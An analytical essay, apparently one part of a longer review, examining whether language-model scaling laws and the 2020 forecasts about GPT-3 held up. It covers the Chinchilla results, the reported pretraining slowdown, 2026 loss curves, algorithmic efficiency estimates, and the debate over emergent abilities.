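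The formula should have raised doubts that GPT-3 had halved the loss. If halving it takes nearly two million times the compute, GPT-3 could not have done so with roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-2. Perplexity did nearly halve, from 10 to about 5.7.

Even the corrected comparison is rough, because GPT-2's figure comes from its own collection of web pages and GPT-3's from a different mixture. The GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, includes a better test, the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text that predates the modern internet and so was unlikely to be in the training data. Perplexity on it fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3. In nats, this is a 16 per cent fall, from 3.58 to 3.02.

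On the final words of the LAMBADA passages, perplexity fell from 8.63 to 3.00, which means the loss on those words roughly halved, from 2.16 nats to 1.10. An average over all text can hide much larger gains on the hardest words to guess, and Gwern's argument about the last fractions of a bit depends on this.

The mistake doesn't affect Gwern's projection for a future model, which uses only the formula. With a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the predicted loss is 1.24, as in the last row of the table. But the mistake does affect his comparison with the past. He thought that GPT-3's new abilities had come with a 50 per cent fall in loss and that the next thousandfold increase in compute would bring a further fall of only about 30 per cent. The corrected figures are about 25 per cent and 28 per cent, so the next fall would be about the same size as the last.

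The formula may not hold that far. The January 2020 paper noted that two of its own laws would eventually contradict each other. If companies added text as slowly as it advised, its law for compute would at some point predict a lower loss than its law for data allowed. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute, and a loss of around 1.7 nats, though it warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Gwern's projection goes far beyond that point.

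### Chinchilla

The contradiction arose partly because the advice was wrong. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and text. A larger model has to train on less text to stay within that amount. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

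For ten times the compute, OpenAI's researchers had recommended training a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow about equally, each to a little over three times as much. They attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and is normally lowered on a schedule during training. OpenAI had used a schedule of the same length for every run, so the results it took from partway through a run were worse than a shorter run with a schedule of matching length would have given.

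They tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model that used about the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had trained on 300 billion. Chinchilla did better on most tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent against Gopher's 60. It also needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

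The rule works out to about 20 training tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 was trained on 1.7. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model of its size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 used. OpenAI did not have that much data. The dataset Brown and colleagues describe held about 500 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered web crawl, and training used less than half of that crawl.

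The shortage of training text also affects the comparison among the eight GPT-3 models, because all of them trained on 300 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model had 23 tokens per parameter, close to the ideal, but the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, had far too few. GPT-3 stayed near the trend line even though the same compute could have trained a better model.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a new formula:

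L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from having a finite model, and the third is the loss from having finite text. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Rounded to two decimals, the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite text | Total loss (nats per token) |
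|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

GPT-3's total of 2.00 does not conflict with the 1.73 from OpenAI's formula, because OpenAI and DeepMind measured loss on different text and split it into tokens differently. Only the differences between the rows matter. Gopher has 60 per cent more parameters than GPT-3, but its loss is only 0.01 nats lower. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would do no better than Chinchilla. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. DeepMind's formula gives a still smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens.

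In 2020, Gwern expected models with trillions of parameters. That expectation depended on a mistaken training recipe, but his broader claim that more compute would lower the loss did not.

OpenAI's formula has no irreducible term, so it implies that enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. If the loss has a floor at 1.69, no amount of compute could halve GPT-3's total loss of 2.00, because more compute can only reduce the excess above the floor. If a company divides its compute in the best way, these constants imply that each tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of that excess. Halving the excess therefore takes about 90 times the compute, compared with the 1.9 million times that OpenAI's formula requires to halve the total loss. But the excess is already small. At GPT-3's compute, the best possible excess is about 0.26 nats, and the next three tenfold increases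 would remove 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. So if there is a floor, returns diminish per tenfold increase too, and the line on the logarithmic graph must bend.

How soon the curve bends depends on the floor, a constant that is hard to measure. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published graphs, refitted the formula and put the floor at about 1.82. That would place GPT-3 only 0.19 nats above the floor, instead of 0.31. The two fits give very similar results for the models that DeepMind trained, but the new one reduces the improvement left to gain by more than a third.

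### The reported slowdown

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the returns to scale were diminishing. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had spoken of the "conviction" that scale would succeed and had since left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman replied on X that there was no wall. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model and very expensive to use, and many users saw too little improvement to justify the price.

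These reports relied mostly on unnamed insiders and impressions of products, and they left out how much compute had increased between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4 used about 70 times GPT-3's compute. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 at about tenfold. By the formula in the GPT-3 paper, 70 times the compute cuts the loss by 18 per cent and ten times cuts it by 10 per cent, so a smaller gain from GPT-4.5 was to be expected even if the scaling trend had not changed.

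That step still cost far more, so the return on each dollar matters. Pretraining can stall even while it still works, simply because a company expects to gain more by spending its next hundred million dollars on the later stages of training. From late 2024, those later stages looked like the better investment.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that people cite the scaling laws as grounds for optimism although the laws describe terrible returns. With the rounded exponent of 0.05 from the January 2020 paper, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). Ord found it remarkable that the curves hold over so many orders of magnitude, but that doesn't make the returns any better. He asked how AI could have improved so much despite such poor returns. Part of the explanation is that companies had increased their spending enormously.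 The rest depends on how useful a small fall in loss is, which the loss itself doesn't measure.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, offers one way to measure the value of small gains in accuracy, based on how errors compound over a long task. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task without a mistake. That length rises to 138 steps at 99.5 per cent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. Going from 99 to 99.5 per cent looks like a diminishing return on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that the model has an even chance of finishing.

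They also ran experiments in which they gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named a few words at every turn and asked for a running total. The task required no knowledge or planning, so it tested only whether a model could keep going. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy also dropped as the task went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes became more likely to make new ones. Using a larger model did not fix this, but letting the model reason before it answered did.

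The arithmetic is compatible with Ord's argument. For small error rates, the length of task that a model can finish is inversely proportional to its errors per step, so halving the errors doubles the length. If errors per step fell only as fast as the average loss, by about 10 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, task length would grow by only about 12 per cent. For scaling to be worthwhile, errors on the steps that matter have to fall much faster than the average loss. The LAMBADA result shows that this can happen, since loss on those final words halved while the average fell by about a quarter. But one benchmark is little evidence of how often it happens, and the frequency cannot be calculated from either the GPT-3 formula or Hoffmann's.

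### Thirteen models on one company's code

For years after GPT-3, the leading companies published almost nothing about the loss of their models, so the public argued over benchmarks and impressions. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. He wrote that modern AI is mostly a matter of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor of text.

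OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, testing each after pretraining on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Until February 2026 the loss falls by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

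The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka took the chart as proof that pretraining had never hit a plateau. He thought it had only become boring while everyone watched the newer methods applied after pretraining. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) also notes that the chart uses the natural logarithm, so the loss is in nats, as in the 2020 formula. However, the loss cannot be compared with GPT-3's 1.73, because code is a different kind of text.

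The chart gives some support to the people who had complained of a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. He makes an exception for GPT-4.5 because it was larger, and notes that it scores about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. If so, GPT-4.5 did lower the loss, as a larger model should, even though it disappointed many users in early 2025, who did not find the difference worth the price.

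Several things could distort the curve. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, could also be a problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary. If its tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and loss per token goes up even when the model is no worse. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the bend. It would not account for the steep fall among the later models, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The mix of training data matters too, since a model that has seen more code will predict code better.

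Jared Kaplan, who led the January 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his own company's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at Anthropic as well, so the decline is not limited to OpenAI's sample of code. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A company can therefore use compute to make its models much more capable without changing this curve.

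A larger problem with using either curve to test the 2020 forecast is that the charts plot loss against time, while the forecast relates loss to compute. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see OpenAI's plot with training compute on the x-axis.

### More compute or better methods?

The missing axis matters because, under a power law, how fast loss falls depends on how fast compute grows. If the training methods stay the same, the rate at which loss falls is proportional to the logarithm of compute's yearly growth factor. To make loss fall seven times as fast, a company must raise that growth factor to the seventh power. If OpenAI had been quadrupling its pretraining compute every year, it would have had to start multiplying it by more than 16,000, which is impossible. If it had been increasing compute by only half each year, it would have had to multiply it by about 17, which is expensive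 but possible. So the bend reflects either much better methods or very slow growth in compute beforehand.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues for slow growth. gw says it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated and then used spare computing power for a series of larger runs. gw does not claim to know this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

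gw's explanation fits the date of the bend and requires nothing unusual. It also suggests a different way to read METR's numbers. If 2026 was a year of catching up, the fairest rate is the average over the whole period, which comes to roughly 0.05 nats a year. That is about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one. Less than a year of data after the bend cannot show whether the steep part will last. And gw's account still combines larger runs with two years of better methods, without saying how much each contributed.

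Others have tried to measure the contribution of method directly, usually as a gain in efficiency, meaning how much less compute a newer recipe needs for the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about three times a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed four. In the GPT-3 formula, a threefold gain in efficiency has the same effect as tripling the compute, which lowers the loss by 5 per cent. Two years of such gains would lower the loss almost as much as another tenfold increase in hardware.

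Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where the gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly known recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Because the training text differed, they could not compare the models by loss, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better text had made training 12 times as efficient over the period and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

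Cleaner text is a separate factor from model size and design, and people in the 2020 debate said little about it. nostalgebraist and Gwern both argued mainly about size, and Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws account for the number of tokens but not their quality.

A gain of 1.9 times a year is well below the other estimates, perhaps because Patel and Han worked with very small models. Their largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and some improvements help only in large runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A mixture-of-experts design might save 10 per cent in a small run and make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. In such a case there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the design and the scale, because each makes the other more effective.

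The startup Magic has published something closer to the graph that Raschka asked for. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. That was about half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, and it cost roughly $0.5 million, so the improvement over GPT-3 did not come from using more compute.

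Magic also trained models with the same recipe at about 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. It measured loss in bits per byte of text, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. On private code, the three tenfold increases in compute cut the loss by 10, 9 and 4 per cent. The cuts were 12, 12 and 6 per cent on research papers, and 13, 16 and 9 per cent on mathematical problems. The first two cuts were about as large as those in the GPT-3 paper, or larger, but the last was smaller on all three kinds of text. The loss may have been approaching a floor it could not go below, or the single largest run may have gone slightly wrong.

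## Did lower loss bring new abilities, and did size alone bring them?

The scaling formulas predict only loss. In 2020, someone who trusted them completely could have forecast the loss of a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 without knowing whether it could do long division. Gwern expected new abilities to appear as loss fell, sometimes abruptly, while nostalgebraist expected larger models to do the same things more reliably. In one set of results in the GPT-3 paper, a new ability did seem to appear almost all at once, and LessWrong's readers argued at length about those results.

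### Ten kinds of sum

Brown and colleagues set all eight models ten kinds of arithmetic problem. Eight kinds were additions and subtractions with numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. The other two were multiplications of two-digit numbers and short calculations with brackets, such as 6 + (4 × 8). They generated 2,000 random problems of each kind, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. In the main version of the test, the prompt held 50 solved problems. These are the scores for addition:

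| Parameters | Two-digit, no examples (%) | Two-digit, 1 example (%) | Two-digit, 50 examples (%) | Three-digit, 50 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 350 million | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 760 million | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
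| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters all scored below 20 per cent on two-digit addition. The 13-billion-parameter model got more than half of the problems right, and GPT-3 got all of them. On TriviaQA, by contrast, each larger model did clearly better than the one before it.

GPT-3 also scored 98.9 per cent on two-digit subtraction and 94.2 per cent on three-digit subtraction. It did much worse on the other arithmetic tasks, solving about a quarter of the four-digit problems, a tenth of the five-digit ones, 29.2 per cent of the multiplications and 21.3 per cent of the calculations with brackets.

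GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. There are only 10,000 possible two-digit sums, but a million three-digit ones. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing a problem, with a plus or minus sign or in words, so it would have missed a sum in a household budget or a list of calories. Still, the 17 additions it found cannot account for the some 1,600 that GPT-3 answered correctly.

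GPT-3's wrong answers in arithmetic often came from failing to carry a one, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that it was calculating. LessWrong readers objected that a program could make the same mistake by looking up each column separately in a memorised table. Such a program would get 55 per cent of two-digit additions right, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to ten or more and require a carry. GPT-3 made no mistakes on two-digit addition, so it must have been carrying. The 13-billion-parameter model scored almost exactly 55 per cent with 50 examples, but this is probably a coincidence, since it scored 73 per cent with one example.

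### The use of fifty examples

Nostalgebraist's two explanations were that GPT-3 already knew how to add or that it could work out any rule from examples. The second would be more remarkable, because a model with that ability could also learn "fake arithmetics", in which the plus sign means something unusual. He thought it would be "wild" to find this in a program trained to predict text. On either explanation the fiftieth example would add little, and he joked that it could only rule out a system that looked like addition 98 per cent of the time.

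The scores mostly support him. One example raised GPT-3's score on two-digit addition from 76.9 to 99.6 per cent, and 49 more added only 0.4 points. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 49 extra examples lowered the score by 17.5 points, which should not happen if a model is learning addition from the prompt. The scores on larger problems support him less clearly. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 went from 34.2 per cent with no examples to 65.5 with one and 80.4 with fifty. The extra examples may have made GPT-3 more reliable at a procedure it already knew, but the paper has no experiment that tests this.

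In the comments, nostalgebraist proposed a test using invented arithmetic. He reasoned that if GPT-3 could learn any rule, it should do nearly as well at invented arithmetic as at ordinary arithmetic, and its score should depend on how complicated the invented system was, not on how closely it resembled ordinary arithmetic. He had been most surprised by how large a model had to be before it could add at all.

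A set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 now comes close to his experiment. The model sees a few solved examples of an unfamiliar rule for changing coloured grids, then must apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model than GPT-3, scored 3 per cent. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). So some models now have the ability that nostalgebraist thought wild, but GPT-3 almost certainly had little of it, and those models were trained in ways that GPT-3 was not.

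### Extrapolating 63 benchmarks

The loss curve did not show whether lower loss brought new abilities. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 LessWrong post, tried to find out from the appendix of the GPT-3 paper, which gives the scores of all eight models on 63 benchmarks and benchmark variants. The post examined how each score changed with model size, formally comparing a straight line with a curve for a few scores and judging the rest by eye. It warns that eight points are few and that extrapolating from them by several orders of magnitude is dangerous.

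The trends fell into rough groups:

- **Levelling off:** HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, CoQA, OpenBookQA, QuAC, RACE, CommitmentBank, ReCoRD, Word in Context and translation.
- **Rising in a straight line:** TriviaQA, WebQuestions, BoolQ, MultiRC, ARC, the Winograd Schema Challenge, the SuperGLUE average and one of the letter puzzles.
- **Rising faster than that:** arithmetic and the other letter puzzles.
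- **Unclear:** the rest, including WinoGrande, school analogies and ANLI.

The author concluded that about half of the tested skills would probably gain little from larger models, and doubted that making GPT-3 larger would let it answer every question.

Scores on some benchmarks in the first group were bound to level off. GPT-3 already scored 90.2 per cent on ReCoRD, where the best fine-tuned system scored 92.5, and it was within a few points of human performance on CoQA. A commenter pointed out that accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a flat curve near the top is no evidence about the model's limits.

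The benchmarks with room to improve are a better test, and the forecast did badly on them. QuAC and RACE test reading comprehension, where DeepMind found some of the largest gains from scale when it built Gopher. The forecast also failed on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues again suspected that the cause was reading only from left to right. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and rose above chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's compute. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM had not done so.

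This is one of the best cases for size alone. Both the people who built GPT-3 and the author who extrapolated its scores saw a flat line and expected it to stay flat, and a larger model of the same general kind proved them wrong. A commenter had suggested that some of the flat tasks might behave as arithmetic had, showing no improvement until the model was large enough. The author replied that arithmetic scores had not jumped, and that OpenAI's graph only made it look that way.

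### Are the jumps real?

After that exchange, researchers debated the same question for years. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of cases. On a mixed test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, scores start to rise sharply at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 series and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. The threshold therefore depends partly on the model and its training data, and better data may lower it.

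In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Errors compound over the digits of an answer just as they do over the steps of a long task. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n digits right with probability p^n. Take six imaginary models, each ten times larger than the last, whose accuracy on single digits improves at a nearly constant rate:

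| Model | Single digits right (%) | Five-digit answers right (%) | Ten-digit answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 60 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 70 | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| D | 80 | 32.8 | 10.7 |
| E | 90 | 59.0 | 34.9 |
| F | 99 | 95.1 | 90.4 |

The models improve gradually, but the last column alone makes it look as if the first three cannot do the task and the ability appears somewhere between D and F. A short test makes this illusion stronger, because model A solves about one ten-digit problem in a thousand and would most likely score zero on a test of 200 problems.

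Schaeffer and his colleagues checked this on models from the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the score also took account of how much probability the model gave each option.

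The 92 per cent is less striking if most of the tasks already used those two scores. The arithmetic experiments are more convincing because they rescore the same answers. But they do not cover two-digit addition, which showed the most famous jump and has answers too short for errors to build up much. Even if all of those answers had three digits, which would favour the theory, the scores with 50 examples would imply that accuracy per digit rose from 45 to 49 per cent between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and then still jumped to 82 per cent at 13 billion.

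Wei and his colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the right answer was already rising while their scores stayed near zero or chance. They replied that this does not show at what size the scores will rise sharply, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the Stanford paper had not fully explained away emergence. Strict scoring is also often appropriate. A payroll program that gets nine digits in ten right is useless, so if larger models go from useless to useful over a short range of sizes, the change matters in practice even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

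In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same text, with the same design and tokens. Models with equal loss did equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved. This also happened under smooth scoring.

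Gwern's argument about prediction depends on something close to this. In this experiment, size matters because larger models reach a lower loss, and models with lower loss have abilities that models with higher loss lack. But the finding holds only when the models are trained on the same text. A model trained on a lot of mathematics can have the same average loss as one trained on novels and be far better at arithmetic.

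The evidence since then partly supports both sides. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, finds that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because other researchers have observed sharp changes in smooth measures and in models' internal representations during a single training run. Another objection is that the abilities are not new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who say that the supposed abilities result from "in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". nostalgebraist would agree. But learning from the prompt also improved with size, so this explanation mostly renames the ability and does little to change the forecast that larger models would keep improving.

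### The same compute, five years later

The 2020 case for a larger GPT depended on size. The ideal test of size alone would be to train a model with GPT-3's recipe, a similar mixture of text, and a thousand times GPT-3's compute. Nobody has published such a model. The opposite comparison does exist, in which the compute stays the same and everything else changes.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and trained with about as much compute as GPT-3. As a mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters on any one token, about a forty-ninth of what GPT-3 uses. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it scores 85.3 per cent on the exam questions of MMLU. Chinchilla, which was trained with more compute than either model, scored 67.5 per cent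 in 2022. The questions have been public since 2020, and some may have been included in later training data, which would raise the newer model's score. Even so, Epoch's comparison puts gpt-oss-20b far ahead of GPT-3, and none of the difference comes from compute.

Several inventions separate the two models. The earliest were instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as requests, and human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Early in 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3. The gain was mostly in working out what the user wants, which nostalgebraist had distinguished from ability at the task itself.

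Prompts that asked for intermediate steps before the answer helped with mathematical word problems, but Wei and colleagues report that in LaMDA they beat ordinary prompts only at about 68 billion parameters. Training a model to write out its steps, in a "scratchpad", helped much smaller models. With this method, eight-digit addition began to improve at 40 million parameters, while GPT-3, over four thousand times larger, had got nine in ten five-digit sums wrong. At least for addition, a change in training method brought an ability that size alone had barely begun to produce.

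OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, turned this into a method of training. The model practises on problems, writes out long chains of reasoning, and learns from which of them succeed. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gave a central estimate that an ordinary model would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match the results on hard science and mathematics questions. Plausible answers ranged from no gain to a hundredfold one. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 per cent more compute than their predecessors. For Anthropic's Claude, roughly half of the gain came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer, each equivalent to about three times as much compute.

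The gpt-oss models show the effects of thinking time and tools more directly, because a user can change both without touching the parameters. These are their scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students:

| Model | Low effort (%) | Medium effort (%) | High effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b with tools | 57.5 | 90.4 | 98.7 |
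| gpt-oss-120b | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b with tools | 72.9 | 91.6 | 97.9 |

Longer reasoning alone raises the smaller model's score from 37 to 92 per cent. At high effort, it writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem in this competition. Tools add 20 points with brief reasoning and 7 with longer reasoning. The larger model took almost ten times as many processor-hours to train, but at high effort it scores less than a point higher.

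But size still matters. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model scores 80.1 per cent and the smaller one 71.5 per cent, also at high effort. OpenAI says the smaller model does worse on questions that depend on knowledge because of its size. A person with enough paper can work out a competition problem, but not the melting point of a compound they have never read about, and the same seems to be true of these models.

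### How much was size?

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency from newer methods and better data disagree widely:

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) | about 2.1 times | Changes in network design and training, 2017 to 2023, extended from small experiments |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 5 or 8 times, depending on the definition | Meta's LLaMA models |
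| Epoch AI | about 10 times, probably between 2 and 50 | Training of all kinds, as a personal best guess |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | about 60 times | The cheapest model to reach a level that others may have reached before |

These numbers measure different things, and the highest partly reflects how easy it is to follow a leader, but they allow a rough estimate. GPT-4.5 came out four and three-quarter years after GPT-3 and used about 700 times as much compute. If better methods were equivalent to doubling compute every year, they contributed a factor of 27, and compute accounts for about two thirds of the combined progress on a logarithmic scale. At a factor of three a year, compute's share is 56 per cent, and at ten it is 37 per cent. So size was probably responsible for between a third and two thirds of the progress.

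Even this division assumes that the two parts are separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the gains it measured, again on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. These are the move from recurrent networks to transformers, which came before GPT-2, and Chinchilla's rule for balancing parameters and text. Epoch's Anson Ho finds this suggestive but points out that the paper extrapolates to about 100,000 times the compute used in its largest experiments. Ho thinks that better data may explain more, because models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

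Reasoning training had to be invented, but its inventors then scaled it up, as had happened with pretraining. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* described a tenfold increase in the compute used for reasoning training between o1 and o3, which came only a few months apart, and warned that such growth would soon reach the limits of the companies' total compute.

Progress sped up at about that time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The timing suggests that reasoning was the cause, but doesn't prove it. Size alone is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which reports that OpenAI trained its flagship GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on the later training of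 a smaller model.

### The sceptics' predictions in late 2026

In 2021 nostalgebraist predicted that larger language models would stay comparatively weak at abstract reasoning. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the company's model Claude until it "far outpaced" its human partner near the end, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how fast a computer can multiply large tables of numbers,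 is exactly 9/4, where many researchers had expected 2. Andreas Maier explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

That prediction failed by a wide margin. In fairness to nostalgebraist, it concerned larger models of GPT-3's kind, and the systems that do mathematics in 2026 have learned from rewards and can use proof checkers. He had also allowed that language models might one day be components of something more intelligent. A checker is especially helpful to an unreliable model, because the model can retry a rejected step before the error spoils everything after it. With a checker, "de-noising" can evidently achieve a great deal, more than nostalgebraist or most of his critics imagined.

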